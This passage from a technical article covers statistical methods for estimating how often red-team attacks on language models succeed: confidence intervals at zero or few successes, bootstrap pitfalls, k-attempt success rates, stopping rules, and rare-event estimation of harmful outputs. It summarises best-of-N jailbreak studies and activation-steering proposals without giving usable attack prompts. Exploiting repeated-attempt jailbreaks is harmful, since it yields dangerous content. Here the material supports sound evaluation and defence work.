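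$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4.11-1.96\times1.45}}=21.9\%.$$

(Counting the added half-success and half-failure as real data makes this 21.1%.)

There are two other ways to build an interval from the same adjustment. A score-type interval resembles Wilson's, because it uses the standard deviation implied by each candidate rate. It contains the rates that satisfy

$$\left|X-np+\tfrac12-p\right|\le 1.96\sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

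The penalised likelihood is the likelihood multiplied by the Jeffreys prior on the log-odds scale. A penalised-likelihood interval contains the rates at which the logarithm of this product is within 1.92 of its maximum.

| 95% interval based on Firth's adjustment | No successes in 30 | One success in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, probability scale | −2.9% to 6.1% | −2.8% to 12.5% |
| Penalised likelihood | 0.01% to 10.4% | 0.6% to 16.1% |
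| Score-type | 0.2% to 13.4% | 1.1% to 18.2% |
| Wald, log-odds scale | 0.1% to 21.9% | 1.0% to 21.2% |

All four intervals are built from the same estimate, but when all thirty attacks fail, the highest upper limit is more than three times the lowest. If the true success rate is just above 6.1%, the probability-scale interval lies entirely below it 15% of the time, compared with the nominal 2.5%.

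The log-odds interval, by contrast, never lies entirely below a true rate under 21%, but it is too wide to support most safety claims. At a true rate of 2%, its coverage is 88%, and every miss is a false alarm, with the whole interval above the true rate. Its upper end is also slightly lower after one successful attack than after none, as with Liu and Kott's modified Wald limit.

Simulations of other models also show that centring an interval on a less biased estimate does not ensure accurate coverage. Kenne Pagui and colleagues estimated the shape parameter of a skewed distribution from 20 observations. When its true value was 5, 95% Wald intervals around Firth's estimate had 68% coverage, and score-type intervals had 87%. When it was 10, coverage fell to 20% for Wald intervals and 84% for score-type intervals. Firth's adjustment had lowered the estimates so much that nearly all of them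 were too low, and the Wald intervals were too short to compensate.

In the petrol-yield model that Kosmidis studied, the regression coefficients had almost no bias, but overestimated precision made their 95% Wald intervals too narrow, with only about 87% coverage. Correcting the bias in the precision could directly improve coverage. But a single attack success rate has no separate precision to correct, because its standard error is calculated from the rate itself.

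Subtracting an estimated bias can worsen coverage. Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 drug trials with 50 patients each, spread over five doses. Maximum likelihood gave no estimate in 19% of the trials. In the rest, its 95% Wald intervals had 96% to 99% coverage for the three parameters, partly because their standard errors were often huge. After subtracting the estimated bias, coverage fell to between 78% and 84%. Coverage was 89% to 99% with Firth's method and 94% to 96% when the likelihood was penalised with the Jeffreys prior. These last two methods differ in the drug model but are the same when estimating a single rate in log-odds.

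Zhang and colleagues still warn against symmetric Wald intervals around penalised estimates, because the likelihood is far from symmetric in small samples. They suggest intervals based on the penalised likelihood instead. For thirty failures, these give an upper limit of 10.4%, much closer to the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit of 11.6% than either Wald version. The 10.4% limit is still too low, because thirty failures have a 3.7% probability when the true rate is just above it.

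### The BCa bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data as if they were the whole population. It draws *n* results at random from the original *n*, putting each one back before the next draw, then recalculates the estimate and repeats the process thousands of times. The simplest interval, the percentile bootstrap, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recalculated estimates.

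The resampling distribution of an attack success rate can be calculated without simulation, because the number of successes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and rate *X*/*n*. If one attack in thirty succeeds, 36% of resamples have no successes, 37% have one, 19% have two and 6% have three. The 97.5th percentile is three successes, so the 95% percentile interval runs from 0% to 10%, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 17.2%.

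Bradley Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, replaces these percentiles with others that allow for bias and skewness. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the percentile for an upper limit as

$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),$$

where *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit and 1.96 for the top of a two-sided interval. If both constants are zero, this reduces to the ordinary percentile.

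The bias-correction constant $z_0$ measures how far the original estimate is from the median of the resampled ones. If a proportion *q* of them lie below the original, then $z_0=\Phi^{-1}(q)$, which is zero when exactly half do. The acceleration constant *a* measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. It is one-sixth of the skewness of the score, so for a success rate

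$$a=\frac{1-2\hat p}{6\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}.$$

For one success in thirty, *a* is 0.158.

DiCiccio and Efron also give a simple approximation that adds a correction to the Wald limit. For a single success rate, $z_0$ is close to *a*, and the correction becomes

$$\widehat{SE}\;a\,(1+2z^2)=\left(\frac{z^2}{3}+\frac16\right)\frac{1-2\hat p}{n},$$

which is exactly Hall's shift. BCa is therefore a computer-based version of the same skewness correction, and programs can apply it to statistics that have no convenient formula.

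### Ties in the resamples

With one success in thirty, 37% of resampled estimates equal the original, whereas with continuous data almost none do. The value of $z_0$ depends on whether the program counts these ties as below the original. DiCiccio and Efron do not count them this way, but *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap* (2013) and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) do. The table shows the results for one success in thirty, calculated from the exact distribution of the resamples.

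| Ties counted as below the original | $z_0$ | Top of two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Half | 0.12 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| All | 0.63 | 30.0% | 23.3% |

Leaving out the ties gives a one-sided limit of 6.7%, below even the Wald limit of 8.7%, so the correction moves the limit in the wrong direction. Including all the ties gives a limit well above the exact 14.9%. Counting half of them works best here and also brings $z_0$ close to *a*, as the theory predicts. *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* explains that the MedCalc statistics program corrects the usual formula for $z_0$, which should be zero when half of the resampled values are at or below the original.

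The same program can give an evaluator two of these answers. If it leaves out ties, entering one success in thirty gives an upper end of 10% for the success rate. Entering the same data as 29 failures in thirty gives a lower end of 70% for the failure rate, or an upper end of 30% for the success rate. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, compared 55 methods and found that unmodified BCa was highly biased and did not treat successes and failures symmetrically. Their modification for ties restored the symmetry and reduced the bias.

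The number of resamples also matters. If all ties are counted as below the original estimate, the upper limit of the two-sided interval is the 99.99997th percentile of the resamples. DiCiccio and Efron suggest about 2,000 resamples, which is too few to estimate that percentile, so the program would return the largest resample, usually five or six successes (17% to 20%). NIST's *bootBCa manual* advises against the method unless the user can generate a very large number of resamples. It also warns that error rates tend to be well above the nominal rate for samples of about ten.

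Counting resamples causes most of this trouble, since the two constants work quite well when they are calculated from formulas. DiCiccio and Efron describe such a version, called ABC. For a Poisson count of seven, its 90% interval is 3.54 to 12.67, very close to their exact interval of 3.57 to 12.58. The standard interval is 2.65 to 11.35. By direct calculation, ABC gives a one-sided limit of 14.9% for one attack in thirty, the same as Clopper-Pearson to one decimal place. ABC's two-sided upper limit is too high, at 19.0% compared with 17.2% for Clopper-Pearson.

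### Why resampling fails at zero

If all thirty attacks fail, every resample contains thirty failures and gives an estimate of 0%. Every percentile is therefore 0%, whichever ones BCa uses. The formula for BCa's skewness constant also divides by zero, and its other constant, $z_0$, is minus infinity if the program leaves out ties and plus infinity if it includes them. More resamples don't help, because the original data contain no successes to draw.

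The studentized bootstrap, also called bootstrap-*t*, resamples the error divided by its standard error. It fails even with a few successes, because any resample without a success has a standard error of zero. Gillibert and colleagues could not compute it for four or fewer successes and used Clopper-Pearson instead. ABC also fails at zero successes, because its constants for a Poisson count are $1/(6\sqrt{\text{count}})$, which is undefined when the count is zero.

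This can understate a risk, as in a medical study that Gillibert and colleagues re-examined. Among 225 patients with blood clots in the lungs who seemed to be at low risk, one had a serious complication. The study reported a 95% interval of 0% to 1.3% without naming its method, which Gillibert and colleagues concluded was probably a percentile bootstrap. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data has an upper limit of 2.4%.

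They then assumed that the true complication rate was 2.18%, and that the study would have used a Clopper-Pearson interval if it had observed no complications. Coverage seemed acceptable at 94.6%, but the interval was entirely below the true rate 4.3% of the time and entirely above it 1.1% of the time. When they let the true rate vary somewhat between studies, those figures became 7.4% and 0.9%.

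*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) adds one invented success and one invented failure before resampling, which can keep the bootstrap from collapsing. In simulations with 10 to 250 trials and true rates from 50% to 95%, this method's coverage was consistently at or above 95%. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage when the true rate was 95%, which mirrors an attack success rate of 5%. BCa had better coverage than the percentile bootstrap but still had problems with small samples and extreme rates.

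For thirty failed attacks, Anglin's method adds one success and one failure, then resamples from the 32 results. The 95th and 97.5th percentiles are both three successes, so the one-sided and two-sided upper limits are both 9.4%. That is close to the exact one-sided limit of 9.5% but below the exact two-sided limit of 11.6%. The limit is above zero only because of the invented success, so it provides no more information about the attacks than the rule of three. For a single rate, Anglin prefers the simple Agresti-Coull formula and reserves the bootstrap for statistics that have no such formula.

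### How many successes a correction needs

The next table shows each method's coverage at true rates just above its limit for a given number of successes, where coverage reaches a local minimum. If the limit for *x* successes is *u* and the true rate is slightly higher than *u*, the method's limit is too low whenever there are *x* or fewer successes.

| One-sided 95% limit, 30 trials | No successes | One | Three | Six |
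|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Close to 0% | 75% | 85% | 89% |
| Hall | 66% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Cai | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Kott-Liu | 89% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When no attack succeeds, an evaluator should report the Clopper-Pearson upper limit. A corrected limit is lower only because it has a greater risk of falling below the true rate. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, Cai's method needs 203 failures in a row, while Clopper-Pearson needs 299. But if the true rate is exactly 1%, 203 failures in a row occur 13% of the time. A bootstrap interval would be misleading here, because both of its limits are 0% after any number of failures.

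Corrections help most when there are one to three successes. For one success in thirty trials, switching from Wald to Kott-Liu raises the upper limit from 8.7% to 13.1% and the local minimum coverage from 75% to 92%. For three successes, the upper limit is 19.0% with Wald, 22.4% with Kott-Liu and 23.9% with Clopper-Pearson. Kott-Liu is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants average coverage close to 95%, provided the 9.5% floor applies when there are no successes. BCa is a poor choice unless the program's documentation explains how it treats ties.

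Clopper-Pearson remains the safer choice for a claim about one model. Gillibert and colleagues recommend mid-P for most purposes, but prefer Clopper-Pearson for comparing a rate with a fixed target in a tightly controlled or regulated setting. They reason that the true rate and the number of trials vary across ordinary studies, so the drops in coverage average out. This averaging does not apply to a red-team exercise that must show a success rate below 10%.

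**With more than about five successes**, the choice of correction matters little. For six successes in 30 trials, the Hall, Cai and Kott-Liu upper limits are between 33.9% and 34.5%, and Clopper-Pearson is 35.7%. For six successes in 300 trials, Hall and Kott-Liu both give 3.7% and Clopper-Pearson gives 3.9%. The Wald limits are still too low, at 32.0% and 3.3%. Gillibert and colleagues found that the Wald interval's average error on either side is acceptable only with more than 40 successes and more than 40 failures, and even then it can be 1.5 times the nominal 2.5%.

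## Success within many attempts and attacks stopped at the first success

The observed rate *X*/*n* is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance. But attackers can often try again, so evaluators also estimate the chance of at least one success in several attempts. And many exercises end as soon as an attack works. The maximum likelihood estimate is biased in both cases, too low on average for success within several attempts and too high when testing stops at the first success.

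### Success within k attempts

If attempts are independent and share the rate *p*, the *k*-attempt success rate is

$$g(p)=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The obvious estimate puts the observed rate into this formula, and statisticians call it the plug-in estimate. To find its bias, expand *g* around the true rate:

$$g(\hat p)\approx g(p)+g'(p)(\hat p-p)+\tfrac12g''(p)(\hat p-p)^2.$$

The middle term averages zero because $\hat p$ is unbiased. The average of $(\hat p-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)/n$, and $g''(p)=-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, so the second-order bias is

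$$-\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}\,p(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The plug-in estimate's bias is always negative when the number of attempts, *k*, is above one. At a true rate of 5% per attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40.1% of the time. With thirty trials, the formula gives a bias of −4.7 percentage points. By direct calculation, the plug-in estimate averages 35.7%, which is 4.5 points too low.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, met this problem when testing OpenAI's Codex, which they scored on whether any of *k* generated programs passed a set of tests. Their unbiased estimate is the proportion of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain a success:

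$$1-\binom{n-X}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Any group of *k* trials chosen without looking at the results contains at least one success with probability *g*(*p*), so the fraction of all groups of *k* that contain a success is an unbiased estimate of *g*(*p*). With one success in thirty trials, a third of the groups of ten include the successful trial, so this estimate is 33.3%, compared with 28.8% for the plug-in estimate.

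The plug-in estimate treats the *k* attempts as draws with replacement from the *n* results, so the same failure can count several times. It therefore overstates the chance that a model's defences hold *k* times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the corresponding case for AI agents that must succeed in all *k* attempts, where the plug-in estimate is also too high.

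The table gives both estimates for ten attempts, based on thirty trials. The last column shows the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limits for *p* after applying the formula for *g*. Because *g* always rises with *p*, the transformed interval contains the *k*-attempt rate exactly when the original interval contains *p*, so both have the same coverage.

| Successes in 30 trials | Plug-in | Subset formula | 95% interval |
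|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% to 70.8% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 33.3% | 0.8% to 84.9% |
| 2 | 49.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% to 91.7% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 71.9% | 19.2% to 95.4% |

The bias is small next to these intervals, and removing it makes the typical error slightly larger. At a true rate of 5%, the root mean squared error is 26.0 points for the subset formula and 24.2 points for the plug-in estimate. The stronger reason to use the subset formula is to compare models tested with different numbers of trials. As Chen and colleagues point out, the plug-in estimate tends to rise with the number of trials even if the model has not changed, and some bias remains when *n* is more than five times *k*. A model that one team attacked 20 times would therefore tend to look safer than an identical model that another team attacked 200 times.

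### More attempts than trials

The subset formula needs at least *k* trials, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer. The reason is simple for a count of successes. Suppose an estimate takes the value $t(x)$ when there are *x* successes. Its average is

$$\sum_{x=0}^{n}t(x)\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x},$$

a polynomial in *p* whose degree is at most *n*. But $1-(1-p)^k$ is a polynomial of degree *k*. When *k* is larger than *n*, the two cannot agree at every value of *p*, whatever values the evaluator chooses for *t*.

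The interval still works, but it says little. With one success in thirty trials, the plug-in estimate for 100 attempts is 96.6%, and the 95% interval runs from 8% to almost 100%. If all thirty trials fail, the one-sided upper limit for *k* attempts is

$$1-0.05^{k/n}.$$

Thirty failures in a row cannot rule out, at the usual confidence level, a 63% chance that the next ten attempts include a success, or a 95% chance that the next thirty do.

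### When some prompts are much weaker than others

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that a tenth of prompts succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average rate is 5%. An attacker who uses a new random prompt for each of ten attempts succeeds at least once 40% of the time, as before. But an attacker who picks one random prompt and tries it ten times succeeds only when the prompt is one of the weak spots, so the chance is

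$$0.1\times(1-0.5^{10})=10.0\%.$$

Using the average rate in the formula overstates this attacker's chances fourfold. The curvature of *g* causes both this error and the plug-in bias, but random error in $\hat p$ biases the estimate downward, whereas averaging the rates of different prompts before applying the formula raises it. For a typical red-team data set, the error from averaging can be much larger.

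Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem. If every problem had that same success rate, 100 samples per problem would solve practically all of them, but Codex solved 70.2% with 100 samples.

Trying each randomly drawn prompt once gives no information about this unevenness, because the distribution of the number of successes depends only on the average rate. With an average of 5%, the chance that ten attempts on one random prompt include a success could be anywhere from 5%, if each prompt always or never works, to 40%, if all prompts have the same success rate. An upper limit from the previous formulas is therefore still valid for this attacker, though it may be far too high. The lower limit is not valid, so an evaluator should use the lower limit for *p* instead.

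Repeating prompts reveals the difference. Two attempts on the same prompt both succeed 0.25% of the time if every prompt has a 5% success rate, but 2.5% of the time in the uneven example. Telling such small probabilities apart takes many more than thirty trials.

### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Several recent methods use repeated attempts to estimate how success rates vary between prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging $(1-p)^k$ over this distribution gives the share of harmful requests that survive *k* attempts, which for large *k* is approximately

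$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Their preferred method starts from the share $A_m$ of requests that *m* attempts have actually broken and uses only α to extrapolate:

$$\hat A_k=1-(1-A_m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

Suppose 100 attempts per request break 60% of requests and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts would leave $10^{-0.4}$, or about 40%, of the other 40% unbroken, so the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is 84%.

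Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for applying the plug-in formula to each request and averaging the results. For attacks on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly altered letters, the true rate under one judge was 92.6%, while the plug-in average was 77.2% and the new prediction was 89.4%. Nine of the twelve new predictions were still too low.

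They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts.

Making 100 attempts on each of 159 requests takes 15,900 trials, and even the smallest design, with ten attempts per request, took 1,590. The method therefore suits automated attacks that can be repeated many times. The targets were also weak, since 72% to 100% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, so the results do not show how well the method works on a model that resists nearly every attack.

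The Beta assumption matters most for requests with very low success rates, where the data are least informative. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that survival falls as a power of *k* only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. A request with a success rate of 0.1% survives 100 attempts 90% of the time, so at that point it is hard to distinguish from a request that can never succeed. It survives 1,000 attempts only 37% of the time. If half of the surviving requests in the example above were impossible to break, the success rate could never exceed 80%, and the prediction of 84% would be too high.

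Feng and colleagues build their confidence interval for the extrapolation from a Wald interval for α and treat $A_m$ as known. If the 159 requests represent a larger population, an observed $A_m$ of 60% has its own standard error of 3.9 points, so the interval can be too narrow.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, and their intervals include uncertainty about the set of tasks. They used records of 80 attempts per task at mathematics and science questions as the reference, and tried to reproduce results for 60 attempts from only five. These results were the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the success rate within k attempts, averaged over k from 1 to 60. With 3,600 questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the plug-in method. On collections of about 30 to 50 questions, it was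 between 4.8 and 6.6 points.

For a mathematics contest with 30 questions, the 95% intervals contained the reference for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. This was an easy test because the intervals also allow for a different choice of questions, while the reference came from the same 30. Tironi and colleagues recommend the subset formula for estimates when each task has at least *k* attempts, and their model for intervals and for estimates when *k* is larger than the number of attempts.

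### Stopping at the first success

Some red teams continue until an attack works and then stop. Let *N* be the number of the trial on which the first success occurs. Its probability is $p(1-p)^{N-1}$, which is largest at $\hat p=1/N$, so the maximum likelihood estimate is again successes divided by trials. Its average is

$$E\left(\frac1N\right)=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{j-1}}{j}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

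When the true rate is 5%, the estimate averages 15.8%, more than three times the true rate. When the true rate is 1%, it averages 4.7%. Early successes cause most of this overestimation. At a true rate of 5%, one exercise in twenty succeeds on the first attempt, which gives an estimate of 100%.

Continuing until there are *r* successes reduces the bias. For two or more successes, the estimate

$$\tilde p=\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

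has no bias, and according to *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. A short argument shows why it works. The last trial must be a success, but the other *r* − 1 successes are equally likely to be anywhere in the first *N* − 1 trials. Given *N*, the first trial was therefore a success with probability (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Averaged over all values of *N*, this must equal the overall chance that the first trial succeeds, which is *p*.

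With *r* = 1, the same argument gives an unbiased but useless estimate of 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise.

Suppose a team tests three prompts, stops at the first success on each, and gets those successes on trials 5, 20 and 35. Dividing one by the number of trials for each prompt and averaging the results gives 9.3%. If the prompts share one rate, the team can treat the data as a single run with its third success on trial 60. Dividing successes by trials then gives 5.0%, and the unbiased estimate is 2/59, or 3.4%.

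Testing until a set number of successes has an advantage over running a fixed number of trials, because the test automatically runs longer when successes are rarer. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites results showing that, with at least three successes, an interval from $\tilde p/\mu_1$ to $\tilde p\mu_2$ can have guaranteed coverage for every true rate, where $\tilde p$ is the estimated rate and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are constants. For three successes in *N* trials and a small true rate *p*, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.62/*N* to 7.2/*N*, so its ends differ by a factor of about 12 however rare success is. Reaching *r* successes takes *r*/*p* trials on average, or 300 for three successes at a rate of 1%.

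### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Suppose two teams each make 20 attempts, and only the last one succeeds. One team had planned exactly 20 trials, and the other had planned to stop at the first success. Their exact 95% intervals have the same lower end, 0.13%, but different upper ends:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{20 trials planned:}\quad&(1-p)^{20}+20p(1-p)^{19}=0.025,\quad p=24.9\%\\ \text{stop at first success:}\quad&(1-p)^{19}=0.025,\quad p=17.6\%\end{aligned}$$

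For the second team, a result at least this favourable to the model means that the first 19 attempts all failed. The success on trial 20 adds nothing to the upper end of the confidence interval, because the exercise had to end with a success at some point.

Many statisticians find this difference unreasonable, because the evaluator's plan for when to stop does not affect how safe the model is. The likelihood is proportional to $p(1-p)^{19}$ for both teams, so under the likelihood principle the two results are the same evidence about *p*. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give both teams an interval of 1.2% to 23.8%. The Jeffreys prior, however, does change with the design, because it depends on the Fisher information.

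Coverage describes how a procedure performs over repeated use, and the two plans are different procedures. The plan with a fixed 20 trials could have produced five successes, while the plan that stops at the first success could have run for 90 trials. An evaluator who promises that an upper limit will be too low at most 5% of the time needs to know which results were possible. That promise is the reason to report a limit for a safety claim, so the stopping rule belongs in the report.

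If the report omits the stopping rule, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval is still safe for a team that stopped at a set number of successes. It has the same lower end as the exact interval for that rule and a higher upper end. Stopping just after a success cannot make a model look safer than it is. The risk comes from continuing after a success in the hope of diluting it with failures.

Real exercises also limit the number of trials. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) develops estimates and intervals for tests that end at a set number of successes or a maximum number of trials, whichever comes first. A cap on trials hardly reduces the bias from stopping at the first success. With a true rate of 5% and at most thirty trials, successes divided by trials averages 15.3%, even though 21% of exercises have no successes and therefore give an estimate of zero.

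For a target of two or more successes, the same argument about the first trial gives an unbiased estimate. It is (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1) if the team reaches its target and the observed rate if it reaches the cap. For a target of one success, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

$$1-0.05^{1/(N-1)}$$

after a success on trial *N*, and the usual 9.5% after thirty failures. A success on the thirtieth trial gives 9.8%, compared with 14.9% for one success in a planned thirty.

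All of this requires independent attempts, so 1/*N* does not estimate the success rate of an attack in which each prompt builds on the model's last reply.

### From an evaluation to deployment

Waiting for successes becomes impractical when they are very rare. At a success rate of one in a million, three successes would take three million trials on average, yet a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. Developers have therefore looked for information in unsuccessful attempts.

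Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output, even if none appears. A developer can read the probability of a specific piece of text directly from the model, without sampling. They converted each probability *q* to a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$, and ranked the prompts by score. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is linear in that score when scores are high. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

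The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100 to 1,000 prompts in the evaluation and 10,000 to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

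Ten scores are a small sample, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts the evaluation includes. They provide no confidence intervals, and they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts, which excludes attackers who adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) distinguishes three likely errors. Noise in the highest scores usually makes such forecasts too high, a bend in the supposed straight line can push them either way, and a rare kind of prompt missing from the evaluation makes them too low. The last error is the worst for a safety claim and could not be detected from the evaluation data.

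Samples of real traffic partly address that problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses them to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The estimates had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with rates measured after release. They did better than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content, including all four whose rates had changed by at least half and two of the other five.

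*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate by extrapolating from versions of the model in which the failure is more common. Its uncertainty bands widen as it extrapolates further but don't account for curvature in the trend. As a check, it includes a direct count of eight failures in 100,000 outputs. The exact 95% interval for that count, calculated directly, is 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, so even 100,000 trials leave the rate uncertain by a factor of more than four.

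### Steering the model towards rare outputs

Another approach makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from an altered model, called the proposal, and gives each harmful output *y* the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{\text{probability of }y\text{ under the original model}}{\text{probability of }y\text{ under the proposal}}.$$

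The sum of these weights divided by the number of samples is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate, provided the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original can.

An importance sampling estimate can still be extremely skewed. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, in two equally common ways. The proposal distribution produces the first kind of failure half the time but the second only once in a million. In 99.9% of exercises with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.1%, a single output with a huge weight raises the estimate to about 5%, or 500 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate, but almost every evaluator would report a figure that is too low.

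*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds its proposal distribution by shifting the model's internal activations in a harmful direction. To keep the importance weights stable, it can generate the first few tokens with the altered model and the rest with the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000, but requires examples of the failure at the start.

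Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights by rewarding outputs for getting closer to the target. They tested more than 300 events on two small models. In the tests that were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million, training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The events included the appearance of particular tokens, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method would find every way of giving dangerous advice.

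Other methods keep the original model and spend more computation on outputs that seem likely to fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals, copy partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. Each response carries a share of the total probability, which the method redistributes so that the final estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. Choosing the right responses to copy requires access to the model's internal representations, which outside red teams often lack. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut off and regenerate part of a completion. They tested this on a small model of children's stories, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried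 the method on events with probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into steps. A probability of one in 100,000, for example, is the product of five probabilities of one in ten, each easy to estimate. The steps measure how close a conversation comes to a region that a safety model associates with jailbreaks. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot confirm that accuracy. SCARCE also provides a one-sided bound that remains valid if the evaluator stops early. It assumes that the estimate at each step is not too high on average, and the final correction from "close to a jailbreak" to "jailbreak" depends on labelled examples from the same population.

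The best estimation method can depend on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu's step-by-step method often did best when the two kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

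They also found that methods that search through prompts often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. An evaluator can calculate an exact upper limit on that probability from a run of failed attempts in direct sampling, but not from a zero in a guided search, unless they know how likely the search was to find each kind of failure.

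## Simulation studies with grouped trials and model comparisons

Five attempts at each of six prompts carry less information than one attempt at each of thirty, because attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Ignoring this can make the upper confidence limit far too low. Comparing two models is harder than estimating one rate. If four of thirty attacks succeed against one model and none of thirty against another, the Wald interval for the difference excludes zero, but Fisher's exact test gives a nonsignificant result. Simulation studies have compared methods for both problems, but most average their results over true rates from 0% to 100%, so they reveal little about how the methods perform when successes are rare.

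### Simulated evaluations of one model

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), or 80,000 data sets in all. They built intervals at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave almost identical coverage.

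Bowyer and colleagues compared the Wald interval, the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The Wald and bootstrap intervals had too little coverage at every sample size. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage throughout, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

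The Bayesian interval contains 95% of the posterior distribution calculated from a uniform prior, and the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution. When the two match, average coverage is 95% by definition, whatever the number of trials, so the result is no evidence about coverage at any particular rate.

Only one in twenty of the simulated rates was below 5%, where most red-team results lie. By direct calculation, the Wald interval's average coverage for rates below 5% is 76% with 100 trials and 49% with thirty. The Bayesian interval's coverage also falls below its average at some low rates. With thirty trials and a true rate of 2%, its coverage is 88%, and whenever it misses, the whole interval lies above the true rate. If all thirty attacks fail, the interval runs from 0.08% to 11.2%. This is the lowest interval that thirty trials can produce, so the Bayesian interval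 can never contain a true rate of 0.05%.

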